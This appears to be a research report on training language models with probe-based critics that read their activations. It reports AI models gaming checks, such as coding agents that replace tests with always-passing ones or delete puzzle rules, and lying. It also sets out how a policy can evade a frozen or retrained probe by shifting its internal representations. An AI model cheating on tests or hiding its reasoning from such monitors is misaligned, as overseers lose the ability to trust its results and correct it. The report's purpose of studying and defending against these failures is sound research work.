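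| Use of the critic | Cheat | Honest solution | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Penalty in proportion to the score, weight 2 | +0.3 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Penalty in proportion to the score, weight 3 | −0.3 | +2.1 | −0.9 |
| Penalty in proportion to the score, weight 10 | −4.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Fixed penalty of 2 points above a threshold | 0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Drop the flagged rollout before averaging | none | +2.0 | −1.0 |

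At a weight of 3, training discourages the cheat, but less than it discourages an honest failure. The cheat ranks below an honest failure only when the weight exceeds 3.75. Developers would also need a weight above 3.75 on a problem where the group contains cheats and failures but no honest solution. If the weight is very large, such as 10, honest failures have a positive advantage, so training reinforces wrong answers merely because they are not cheating.

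The best weight therefore depends on how often the policy can solve the problems honestly. Wong and colleagues make a similar calculation for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time and deducts 3 points for each flag. Cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25. At a success rate of 20%, their policy's starting point, an honest attempt would also earn 0.8, so the penalty would not make honesty more rewarding than cheating. In their experiments without a monitor, easier problems reduced the share of runs in which the policy learned to cheat from 100% to 60%.

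Their tests of penalty weights fit this arithmetic. Penalties worth half the reward for correct code did not stop the policy, Qwen3-4B, from learning to cheat. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better, but when the penalty was proportional to the critic score and weighted at twice that reward, in 40% of runs the policy ended up producing only incorrect answers.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, found that results depended just as sharply on the weight, λ. They trained Qwen3-8B as a coding agent and prompted it to make the tests pass by any means. A passing solution earned 1 point, minus λ times the score of a probe on the agent's own activations. If the probe scores a cheat near 1 and an honest failure near 0, the cheat earns more than the failure until λ reaches about 1.

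| Penalty weight | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

Longer training eliminated the remaining cheating at a penalty weight of 1, so a penalty close to the threshold may work slowly. Longer training was not enough at a weight of 0.5. Strong penalties also more than tripled the share of attempts that passed honestly, though not all of those programs were correct. About 16 to 17% of attempts under strong penalties passed honestly and also passed a set of hidden tests, up from 3 to 6% without a penalty. The probe added only 0.1 seconds to training steps of about 107 seconds.

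The probe's labels also affected which behaviour the reward could discourage. Jiang and colleagues labelled every attempted shortcut as positive, whether or not it fooled the tests. When they counted only successful cheating as positive, most of their detectors scored failed attempts lower than honest work on problems where the agent could edit the tests. A penalty based on such a detector would not punish failed attempts, so the agent could keep trying to cheat.

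The critic can also supply the main reward instead of a penalty, as the rubric probe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write tasks, using a simple check to filter out invalid tasks and a probe's score to rank the valid ones. The check stops the policy from earning reward for malformed text that the probe scores highly. Other methods adjust the advantage, for example according to how far a rollout's activations lie along a direction associated with shortcuts.

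### Adding a penalty to the loss

A penalty in the loss can use the same critic and the same weight as a penalty in the reward, but it reaches the policy by another route. Let θ stand for the policy's weights, and let c_θ(y) be the critic score for rollout y, computed from the policy's own activations. The expected score is Σ π_θ(y) c_θ(y), a sum over all possible rollouts. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two parts:

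∇Σ π_θ(y) c_θ(y) = Σ c_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇c_θ(y)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is the same as

E[c_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇c_θ(y)]

The left-hand part changes how likely each rollout is. The right-hand part keeps the rollout's text fixed and changes its score, which it can do only by changing the activations. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this formula for any calculation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps.

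The activation from the opening example shows what the right-hand part does. Its critic score was 0.83, and the gradient of that score with respect to the three activations is

c(1 − c)w = 0.14 × (1.5, −0.5, 0.4) ≈ (0.21, −0.07, 0.06)

To lower the score, training adjusts the policy's weights so that the first and third activations fall and the second rises. Moving the activations by about 0.98 in the direction opposite to w would lower the score to 0.5 without changing the answer's text.

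Ordinary policy-gradient code computes only the left-hand part, because it treats the reward as a fixed number and differentiates only the log-probability of the rollout. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the same split for the KL penalty, which some training code puts in the reward and other code puts in the loss. Either placement alone generally gives a biased gradient, but using both recovers the correct gradient up to a constant factor when the policy trains on its own fresh rollouts. One common estimate of the KL penalty needs only the reward term, because its other part averages to zero. For a critic score, the right-hand part does not average to zero in general. If the critic reads a frozen copy of the model, c does not depend on θ, so the right-hand part is zero and ordinary code computes the whole gradient.

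A reward can use any number from the critic, including a yes-or-no flag, but a loss penalty needs a score that changes smoothly with the activations, because a flag has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The penalty's gradient gives an exact direction in which to change each activation, whereas training with a reward requires many noisy samples to find out which rollouts are better. Schulman and colleagues note that when both methods are available, gradient estimates from rewards tend to have higher variance.

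If the right-hand part is left out, no update is calculated to alter the activations on a given text so that its critic score falls. The activations can still shift to where the critic no longer scores them correctly. The policy uses the same weights to choose its words and to compute its activations, so an update that makes some rollouts more likely also shifts the activations on others. The policy can also learn to write text that leads to states the critic scores incorrectly, because each token affects the activations at later tokens. Wong and colleagues found that activations shifted towards lower critic scores under ordinary reward penalties, but not when they only dropped the flagged rollouts.

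Wehner and Fritz tested a loss penalty on the same small model that they had trained with DPO. This time the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments, and the aim was to let it learn from them without becoming more toxic itself. The loss was

L = L_text + λ p(h)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and p(h) is the probe's estimate of toxicity from the average activations at layer 20. The text comes from a fixed dataset, so the policy samples nothing, and the penalty acts entirely through the activations. The probe itself stays frozen.

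Training without the penalty raised the toxicity of the model's replies from 22% to 38%. Training with the penalty raised it to 35%, whether Wehner and Fritz used one probe or rotated among ten. They also measured how well three kinds of probe could still detect toxicity after training: the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training method | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
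|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses pairs | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

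The loss penalty lowered the training probe's AUC from 0.974 to 0.942, while a new probe reached 0.973. This is consistent with the activations having moved away from the original probe's direction while toxicity remained readable along another. But the change is small and comes from a single run.

In the DPO runs, probes remained more accurate when a probe had chosen the pairs than when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a policy to tell apart responses with different probe scores favors preserving the features the probe reads. But the DPO loss uses only the probabilities of the two texts in each pair, so any such effect would have to come from which replies the probe had picked. Further runs could show whether the difference is real.

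The penalty's effect on toxicity is just as uncertain. Toxicity fell from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies out of 100. When the penalty's weight was raised from 1 to 1,000 in a separate test, toxicity varied between 32% and 42% with no consistent trend. Part of the problem may be that the probes had learned from the model's own replies, while the penalty applied them to comments written by people.

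The experiment does not establish that choosing pairs is better than penalising the loss, because the two methods were tested with different training goals. Toxicity fell in the DPO runs, which trained the model to prefer its less toxic replies. It rose in the fine-tuning runs, which trained the model to imitate toxic comments and used the penalty to limit the damage. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and goal for both methods, with several training runs of each.

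## Which states to read, and what the score may change

A policy can sometimes lower its critic score by changing its activations instead of its behaviour. How easily it can do this depends on which activations the critic reads, whether the critic changes along with them, and which of the policy's weights the score can update.

### Four ways to read the policy

| Arrangement | What the critic can detect | What it misses | Extra work |
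|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy reads the policy's text | Whatever the original model represents when it processes the text | Anything the policy has come to represent differently | A pass of the copy over every rollout |
| A frozen critic reads the live policy | The property in the policy's own states, as long as they keep their original form | The property once training has moved it | Almost none |
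| Developers retrain the critic at intervals | The property in any form that a new probe can fit | Changes since the last retraining, and forms that no such probe can fit | New activations, and often new labels, each time |
| Training recomputes the critic at every step and keeps the gradients through its construction | The same, without the delay | Forms that the probe cannot fit, and cases unlike the labelled ones | A forward and backward pass over labelled examples at every step |

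A critic that reads a frozen copy's activations scores the text as the old model represents it. Suppose a coding policy learns during training that an obscure setting makes the test program skip a file. When the policy writes that setting into its code, its activations may represent the skipped tests. The frozen copy never learned this, so it may represent the same line as ordinary configuration. The difference between the two models' representations is likely to grow as the policy learns more. It matters less for a critic of factual accuracy, such as the one Prasad and colleagues use, because the label depends only on the text.

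In Parekh and Goyal's experiment, running the copy on each rollout took more than half as long as a policy update. Developers who train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged model, can recover the copy by switching the adapter off, so they don't have to store a second model.

The other arrangements read the policy's own states. Suppose each state has only two entries, with honest answers at (0, 0) and lies at (2, 0). Let μ⁺ be the average activation of lies, μ⁻ the average activation of honest answers, and m the midpoint between them. A difference-of-means critic has weights w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and scores an answer with activation h as σ(w·(h − m)). Here w is (2, 0) and m is (1, 0), so a lie scores 0.88 and an honest answer 0.12. Now suppose training moves the policy's representation of lies while the text of the lies stays the same.

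| Where the policy represents lies | Score from a frozen copy | Score from a frozen critic | Score from a retrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), as before training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2), another direction | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| (1, 0), closer to honest answers | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| (0, 0), the same place as honest answers | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

When lies move to (0, 2), the frozen critic scores them as honest, although a new probe would still find them. Developers who looked only at the critic's scores could mistake this for success. The arrangement is attractive because it adds little overhead, and the overhead was negligible for Jiang and colleagues' coding agent.

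A retrained critic can detect the lies after they move to (0, 2), but when lies and honest answers share the same activations, it gives both a score of 0.50. How much work retraining takes depends on the labels. If the label is a fact about the text, developers can run a stored set of labelled answers through the current policy and fit the probe again. But if the label concerns the policy's reasons for giving an answer, old answers may no longer be good examples, so developers need new rollouts and new labels.

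Recomputing the critic at every step changes what the gradient can do. A reader of a post on training with interpretability tools suggested building the probe from labelled honest and dishonest examples inside the training step, so that the gradient flows through the probe's construction as well as through the answer it scores. For a typical lie, with h = μ⁺, the score before the logistic function is

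w·(μ⁺ − m) = ½‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖²

Moving lies from (2, 0) to (0, 2) leaves this distance unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by it. But moving them to (1, 0) cuts the value from 2 to 0.5. If the loss only penalised the score, the gradient would therefore push lies and honest answers together, which would destroy the critic. The suggestion avoids this by also rewarding the probe's accuracy. With E for the probe's error on the labelled examples and c for its score on the policy's answer, the loss becomes

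L = L_task + λc + γE

where λ and γ set the weights of the two added terms. The policy could still keep the labelled lies readable while representing its own new lies differently, or encode the difference in a form that no weighted sum can detect. The reader who made the suggestion doubted that training would often find such an encoding, because it would complicate the network without improving its work. That is a guess about training, and the suggestion came with no experiment. It would also be fairly expensive. With 512 rollouts in a batch and 512 labelled examples of similar length, each update would process twice as many texts.

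### Two systems with frozen critics

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to base its answer on, but the model may still add claims that the documents don't support. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, divide the work among three agents, which plan the query, select the evidence and write the answer. Each agent is an adapter on the same frozen model, and all three receive the same reward:

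R = F1 − 0.08H

F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, and H is a critic's estimate of the risk that the answer is false. The critic reads attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each selected head, it measures the length of the output vector at every token of the answer, then takes the average, maximum, minimum and spread of these lengths. A small neural network computes H from these statistics. Jia and colleagues trained the network on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and then froze it.

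Jia and colleagues give two reasons for freezing both the critic and the underlying model. A changing critic would change the reward that the agents optimise, and a changing model would alter the features on which the researchers had calibrated the critic. Even with the model's weights frozen, the features can shift if the answer-writing adapter is on during scoring, because the adapters modify the attention layers that the critic reads.

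The critic had an AUC of only 0.76 on held-out TruthfulQA pairs, but with Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of the trained system's answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the best competing multi-agent system. The comparison with and without the critic measured task scores, not unsupported claims, so it does not show how much of that reduction came from the critic. Adding the critic raised F1 on the same benchmark from 44.4 to 47.9. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the critic scores among the answers in each batch, F1 was 46.2, so about half of the gain appeared even when the penalties had no connection to the answers. However, shuffling also lowered recall by nearly ten points compared with the real scores.

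Freezing a critic also preserves its mistakes. In one example, the system was asked why a Russian grand duke's wife had died, and the selected passages did not give the cause. The system answered "not mentioned", and the critic gave that answer a high risk score and penalised it. Jia and colleagues present this as a successful detection because the reference answer was "stroke". But the system's answer was faithful to the evidence, and the critic was meant to encourage such faithfulness. A frozen critic that makes this error systematically will keep discouraging the system from honestly admitting that it doesn't know, until training ends.

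The other system trains a reward model that writes out its evaluation. It lists criteria, decides which of two responses is better on each, and then names an overall winner. If it is trained only on the overall winner, the model can choose a winner first and then adjust its verdicts on the criteria to match. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reward for agreeing with a second model, which judges one criterion at a time without seeing the other verdicts or the overall choice. If the reward model favours response A on all five of its criteria and the second model agrees on three, it receives 3/5 of this reward.

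Chen and colleagues call the second model a probe, but it is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that reads text, so in this report's terms it is an output judge. They freeze it so that it and the policy cannot adapt to each other. If both kept learning from the same verdicts, they could agree on wrong ones, and the reward would rise without the evaluations improving. Removing the criterion reward lowered the accuracy of individual verdicts from 65.8% to 56.5%, measured against evaluations derived from human feedback, which supports using a separate judge. Neither team compared its frozen critic with one it kept updating, so the case for freezing rests on their arguments.

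### The dispute over retraining

A frozen critic becomes less useful as the policy's states drift, and the obvious fix is to retrain it. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this kind of research in general but is more concerned about methods that retrain a probe regularly, for instance every 100 steps. He thinks such training seems likely to produce a model whose states are hard for any probe to read, whereas after training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one to check the result.

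The two-number example shows why the schedule could matter. Once lies have moved to (0, 2), a frozen critic no longer penalises them, so it stops pushing the policy to move them further. A retrained critic detects them there and penalises them again. As long as the policy keeps lying, it can escape every new linear critic only by moving lies to where no weighted sum separates them from honest answers.

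The policy could also stop lying. Nanda argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so evading the critic only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour. Retraining makes evasion harder, and Nanda concedes it would probably make the method more effective. Retraining could thus make honesty more likely but any remaining dishonesty harder to find.

One reader of the post replied that retraining repeats a risk developers have already accepted, since training against the original probe also carried some risk of producing unreadable states. If the states moved but a new linear probe can still read them, the reader argued, that suggests this policy tends to move its states in ways that linear probes can read, so the next round should be no riskier than the last. Nanda answered that each round adds pressure toward unreadable states, and that enough rounds will eventually produce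 them.

The risk over a long run depends heavily on the risk per round. If each round independently had a 5% chance of making the states unreadable, the chance of this happening within 20 rounds would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 0.1% per round, it would be 2%. Both sides could therefore be right about a single round and still disagree about a long run. The reader expects the risk to stay low after a few harmless rounds, while Nanda expects the pressure to accumulate, in which case the rounds would not be independent. Researchers could settle this by fitting new probes of several kinds after each round.

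Other readers cared more about keeping at least one detector out of training than about how often developers retrain the critic. If training against a detector removes all signs of bad behaviour, developers need some other way to tell whether the behaviour has gone. Nanda agreed this is a real concern but noted that internal states allow many kinds of detector. A nonlinear probe or an activation oracle might still work after a linear probe had failed. Nanda also thought retraining probes during a large run would be a considerable nuisance, but another participant estimated that the necessary changes would take a few days.

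The worry applies to critics whose scores the policy is rewarded for changing. POISE refits its probe at every step, but the probe only estimates expected reward, and the policy gains nothing on average by changing the estimate. Frequent retraining should therefore be much safer for a value estimate than for a penalty on lying.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Many AI safety researchers object to any training that depends on interpretability tools. As the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how AI systems built like brains might acquire their motives. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he accepts the objection for language models but thinks that the human brain avoids the most direct form of the problem.

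Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Some innate part of the brain must therefore respond to a belief, which is a pattern of activity in the person's learned model of the world. In his terms, that innate part is an interpretability system, because it takes in activations and returns a score.

His diagram keeps the learned beliefs and the learned desires in separate boxes, each with its own way of updating. With compassion, it works as follows:

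1. A person hears that a friend is ill and alone. The belief box now represents the friend as suffering.
2. The innate reader detects this pattern and returns a negative score, which becomes part of the reward.
3. The reward updates the desire box, which assigns a value to each thought or plan. Plans that leave the friend alone lose value, and plans to visit gain it.
4. The belief box learns separately, from its errors of prediction. If the friend turns out to be well, the belief changes because it was wrong.

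In Byrnes's simplified model, desires are a weighted sum of beliefs. Let x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ represents that the friend is suffering and x₂ that the friend has been comforted. The innate score is r = x₂ − x₁, and the value of a situation is V = d·x. A simple learning rule moves the value towards the score:

d ← d + 0.5(r − V)x

At first, d = (0, 0). The person stays at home and believes that the friend is suffering, so x = (1, 0) and r = −1, and the rule changes d to (−0.5, 0). The next time, the person visits, so x = (0, 1) and r = 1, and d becomes (−0.5, 0.5). A plan that ends with the friend comforted is now worth 0.5, and one that leaves the friend suffering is worth −0.5.

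The person could also escape the negative score by ceasing to believe that the friend is suffering. In Byrnes's scheme, the reward cannot directly train the person to do this, because no gradient runs from the score back to the belief box, whose states the reader depends on. A penalty in a language model's loss does create such a gradient, which adjusts the weights that produce the activations.

Reward can still affect beliefs indirectly, because desires influence what people do, and what they do determines what they learn. Someone who finds a friend's illness painful to think about might stop phoning, and their beliefs about the friend would go out of date without any reward having changed them directly. Byrnes also pointed out in the discussion that people can come to avoid triggers of innate social reactions, such as eye contact, while still knowing what the other person feels. The belief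 is then accurate and available, but it has much less influence on what the person wants.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes corrected his account. Suppose a deception probe contributes to the reward, and the belief box already contains two deceptive plans, of which only plan A sets off the probe. Learning to predict the world creates no pressure to come up with plan B as a way to escape the probe. But if the system ever happens to follow plan B, it gets the benefit of deception without the penalty, so it will follow plan B more often. A plan that only partly avoids setting off the probe might also earn some reward, and the system could then improve it step by step.

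Plan B's rarity would offer little protection in a large training run. If deception earns 1 point, an alarm subtracts 2 and honesty earns 0.3, then plan A scores −1 and plan B scores 1. Even if the policy follows plan B in only one rollout in a thousand, a batch of 512 rollouts has a 40% chance of containing it, and ten batches have over a 99% chance. Byrnes still considers the scheme less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because the reward cannot directly reshape the beliefs to make plan B possible. How much this protects depends on how many plans like plan B the system already knows.

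### LeCun's cost module and Herd's critic

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a related design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent with six modules, including a world model that predicts the results of actions and a cost module that measures the agent's discomfort. The cost module consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost, so that the agent can judge a plan before it reaches the outcome. In lecture slides, LeCun (2022) describes the trainable part as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning.

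LeCun's intrinsic cost corresponds to Byrnes's innate reader, and his trainable critic roughly to the desire box, but the two designs differ in where gradients can go. Every module in LeCun's design is differentiable, and Meta AI quotes him as saying that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". Suppose the world model, with weights φ, predicts the state s = M_φ(a) after action a, and C(s) is the cost of that state. Planning uses ∇_a C(M_φ(a)) to find an action with a better predicted result. If learning also used ∇_φ C(M_φ(a)), the world model would change to predict a better result for the same action, which is wishful thinking. Byrnes's separation allows the gradient to be used for planning but not for updating the world model. Meta's account does not specify which weights the cost may update.

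Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raises a different objection to the design. LeCun suggests that perceiving joy in nearby people could lower an agent's intrinsic cost and so produce empathy. Byrnes imagines developers implementing this by asking people to label video frames, training a classifier on the labels, and freezing it inside the cost module. The classifier would have to judge situations unlike any in its training data. An agent that enjoyed films of happy people might learn to edit them and discover odd textures that the classifier scores higher than any real person's happiness. The trainable critic has a similar problem, because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. A search over many plans will tend to find those whose cost the critic underestimates.

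The classifier could read the world model's internal states instead of video. When a reader suggested this, Byrnes replied that it creates a conflict, because the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. A reader then suggested letting the world model change only slowly, or only between versions of the system, so that the other modules and the people overseeing them could adjust. Jia and colleagues freeze the model under their critic for much the same reason. Byrnes's scheme has the same conflict, because prediction keeps changing the beliefs that a fixed component has to read.

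Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain's reward system, suggests setting a critic's values directly instead of training them. Herd's idea assumes a system that has already learned many concepts, whose behaviour a critic largely governs, and that people still control. Developers would prompt it to think about something like "helping humans get things they want", then turn up the critic's weights on whatever representations were active. If x_c is the activation during that thought, a simple version is

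d ← d + k·x_c

where k is a positive number. This resembles building a probe from examples, except that the resulting direction determines what the system values. It could also share a weakness of such probes. A system that thinks about helping people because a prompt told it to may also represent the prompt, the conversation and talk about kindness. Suppose x_c = (1, 1), with one entry for people getting help and one for discussing help. The new critic then values a pleasant conversation about helping as highly as help itself. Subtracting the activations from a neutral conversation on a similar subject might remove some of the unwanted part.

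Herd acknowledges that developers would still have to evoke the right representations, decide what they want the system to value, and worry about its values shifting later. A reader pointed out that someone who has never tried heroin may not want it, even though their reward system would respond strongly if they tried it. What a person wants therefore depends partly on habits and plans learned over a lifetime, and setting the critic alone might not control it.

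Training the critic on reward instead brings back the reporter problem. Suppose people reward a chatbot for answers they judge honest, but misjudge 10 answers in 100. A critic that checks the truth then predicts the reward correctly 90 times, while one that checks what those people believe is right every time. Training therefore favours the second critic, which gives high scores to answers that match what people already think. The critic may also be less likely than the world model to form the same concepts as people, because it only has to predict reward, while the world model has to match the world. A patchwork of cues could predict reward well enough in training and fail elsewhere.

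### Making the separation in a language model

A language model uses the same weights to represent the situation and to choose the next token, with no separate parts for beliefs and desires, so an update to either function can affect the other. To apply Byrnes's idea, developers would need to find weights that control what the model pursues but not what it represents, or train a model to have such weights. They would then have to let the critic change only those weights.

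A crude version would divide the network by layer. Suppose the critic reads layer 19 of 32, and its score can update only layers 20 to 32. For a given text, the activations at layer 19 don't depend on later layers, so these updates can't change that text's score. The task reward could still update every layer. In GRPO, the advantage before scaling is the task part minus the weighted critic part, so training code could compute a separate gradient for each part and apply the critic's gradient only to layers 20 to 32.

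This would stop the critic's penalty from directly changing what the critic reads, but the layers do not divide neatly into beliefs and desires. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy direction, for example, was easiest to read at layer 19 but had the most influence much earlier in the network. A cut at layer 19 would also prevent the critic from correcting some of the most influential layers. The task reward could still change the lower layers, and might make lies that earn reward harder to read. The policy could also learn to write text that the critic scores wrongly, as in Byrnes's plan B.

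Gradient routing is a more general tool for deciding which data can update which weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply masks to the gradients, chosen separately for each piece of data. If a is the output of a layer and m is the mask, training code can replace a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

The stop function leaves the value of *a* unchanged but blocks its gradient. The network therefore computes the same output for any mask, but a mask of 0 prevents that example from updating the layer through this path. A mask of 1 lets the whole gradient through.

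Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to cheating. They added two adapters to a frozen language model, one to keep and one to discard after training. A rollout updates both adapters unless a monitor flags it. A flagged rollout keeps its full reward but updates only the second adapter, at double strength. If the method has worked, removing the second adapter also removes the cheating.

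Suppose a flagged cheat and an honest solution each earn 1 point, and two honest failures earn nothing. The method leaves the cheat out of the average reward, which is then 1/3. Before scaling, the honest solution has an advantage of 0.67 and each failure has −0.33, and these three rollouts update both adapters. The cheat also has an advantage of 0.67, but it updates only the adapter that will be discarded.

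Ward and colleagues tested this on number puzzles, where Qwen3-8B had to return a solution and the function that tests it. Their monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but not when it removed one of the puzzle's rules. A reward penalty eliminated the replacement tests, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts. With routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts during training. Removing the adapter reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both adapters learned from every rollout, the model still cheated in about 22% of rollouts after one was removed.

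Under this method, Byrnes's plan B has no advantage over plan A, because an alarm does not reduce the reward. But undetected cheating still updates the adapter that developers keep. Ward and colleagues suggest that the method may have worked anyway because the policy had little incentive to explore undetected cheats once detected ones were earning full reward. This does not explain all of their results, because in some smaller experiments the policy kept producing undetected cheats throughout training and the method still worked. They also suggest that the discarded adapter may absorb some of what the model learns from undetected cheats, but they found only weak evidence for this.

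Routing can also remove useful skills, because honest rollouts update both adapters and discarding one loses part of what the model learned from them. To limit this, Ward and colleagues also trained the model with only the retained adapter active, on programming problems where it could not cheat. Omitting this extra training made no significant difference on the puzzles. But a 135-million-parameter model was also tested in six simple environments, where the extra training used a penalty on flagged cheats. Omitting that training reduced task performance to nearly zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third. The method can also fail if the policy learns to cheat in every rollout, leaving no honest success to reinforce.

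The monitors in these reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules applied to text. A representational critic could replace them, but its readings might shift as the adapters changed the policy's states, even without a reward for evasion. The division also differs from the one Byrnes describes. It separates flagged rollouts from the rest, and each adapter can change both what the model represents and what it does.

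Developers could test a closer approximation by training the same policy twice with the same critic penalty, letting the penalty update all the weights in one run and only those meant to control the policy's goals in the other. If the separation worked, the restricted run would reduce lying about as much as the unrestricted one, preserve task performance, and leave the remaining lies easier for new probes to detect. It is unclear whether developers could impose this division on a finished model or would have to build it in during pretraining, and how much ability the model would lose.

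## A worked case: rewarding a model for repairing its false claims

It is easier to freeze a copy of a model than to separate its beliefs from its goals. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to repair false claims in its own long answers. Goodfire published the method in February 2026 as reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The finished system reduced false claims by 58% compared with the original model, but the trained model on its own accounts for only 10 of those 58 percentage points.

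### Questions, labels and probes

The prompts came from LongFact++, which covers subjects such as medicine, law and history. Each prompt ended with the same instruction to give detail, so that the answers would contain many specific facts. Gemma answered about 21,000 prompts four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the checkable claims in each answer and searched the web to label them as supported, not supported or undecided. It checked every claim twice, and a claim counted as undecided if the checks disagreed. This produced almost 5 million labelled claims, about 65 per answer, and 23% of the claims were not supported.

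To collect examples of repairs, Prasad and colleagues showed Gemma each unsupported claim, said that a grader had flagged it, and asked whether to maintain it, retract it, or correct it with a replacement. Gemini then graded the retractions and corrections. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding another, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

Four probes learned to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations:

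| Probe | What it predicts | Layers it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error | 20 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right thing | 20 and 30 |

The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others are attention probes. The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out claims when Gemini marked where each claim began and ended. The correction and retraction probes, which supply the reward, were trained on about 628,000 graded repairs of unsupported claims. Their training data included no attempts to repair true claims.

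### Rewarding the repairs

At each training step, the policy answers new questions and the frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers. If the classification probe gives a claim at least a 0.7 probability of being unsupported, the claim becomes a candidate for repair. The policy then receives the claim in a fresh context and writes 32 repairs, choosing an action for each. The frozen copy processes the repairs too, and the matching reward probe scores them.

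A repair could score well on the probe and still be vague or hard to read. The original Gemma therefore also serves as an output judge, and its verdicts limit the reward. For a correction, the reward is:

- −0.2 if the text is unreadable, badly formatted or too long
- 0 if the text is vague, mentions the fact-checking exercise, or takes a different action from the one the policy chose
- otherwise p, the probe's probability of success, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, or at most 0.65 if the replacement is not specific enough

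The first two rules also apply to retractions. A retraction that passes them earns 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so the policy might otherwise learn to withdraw everything. The penalty λ pushes it towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions. It starts at 0, and if r is the share of retractions among the valid repairs in a step, the update is

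λ ← λ + 0.2(r − 0.4)

By step 60, the policy correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught but fixed fewer than 3% of them. By step 96, it retracted only 21% and fixed 10%. A rising penalty on retractions may explain this change.

Training ran for 360 steps with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. Each step used 32,768 repairs, for a total of nearly 12 million. A KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from a reference model. The reference was the original Gemma at first, but every 192 steps the current policy replaced it.

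### An invented claim, from answer to repair

The claim in this example and all its scores are invented. The policy is asked about the Golden Gate Bridge and writes that it "opened to traffic in May 1935". The correct year is 1937. The localisation probe marks the phrase as one claim, and the classification probe gives it a 0.86 probability of being unsupported, which is above the threshold. The policy then writes repairs, six of which appear below. The penalty λ is 0.10, and the advantages are calculated as if these six were the whole group.

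| Repair | Text checks | Probe score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: it opened in May 1937 | Passes | 0.81 | 0.81 | +0.48 |
| Correction: it opened later in the 1930s | Not specific enough | 0.74 | 0.65 | +0.32 |
| Retraction: the 1935 opening date is uncertain | Passes | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.19 |
| Correction: it opened in May 1936 | Passes | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Retraction: some of that may be wrong | Vague | Not used | 0 | −0.33 |
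| Garbled text | Unreadable | Not used | −0.20 | −0.53 |

Training makes the first three repairs more likely and the others less likely. The clear retraction has the highest probe score, but its reward is only 0.65 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.52. If 60% of the valid repairs in this step were retractions, λ would rise to 0.14, and the reward for the same retraction would fall to 0.49 at the next step.

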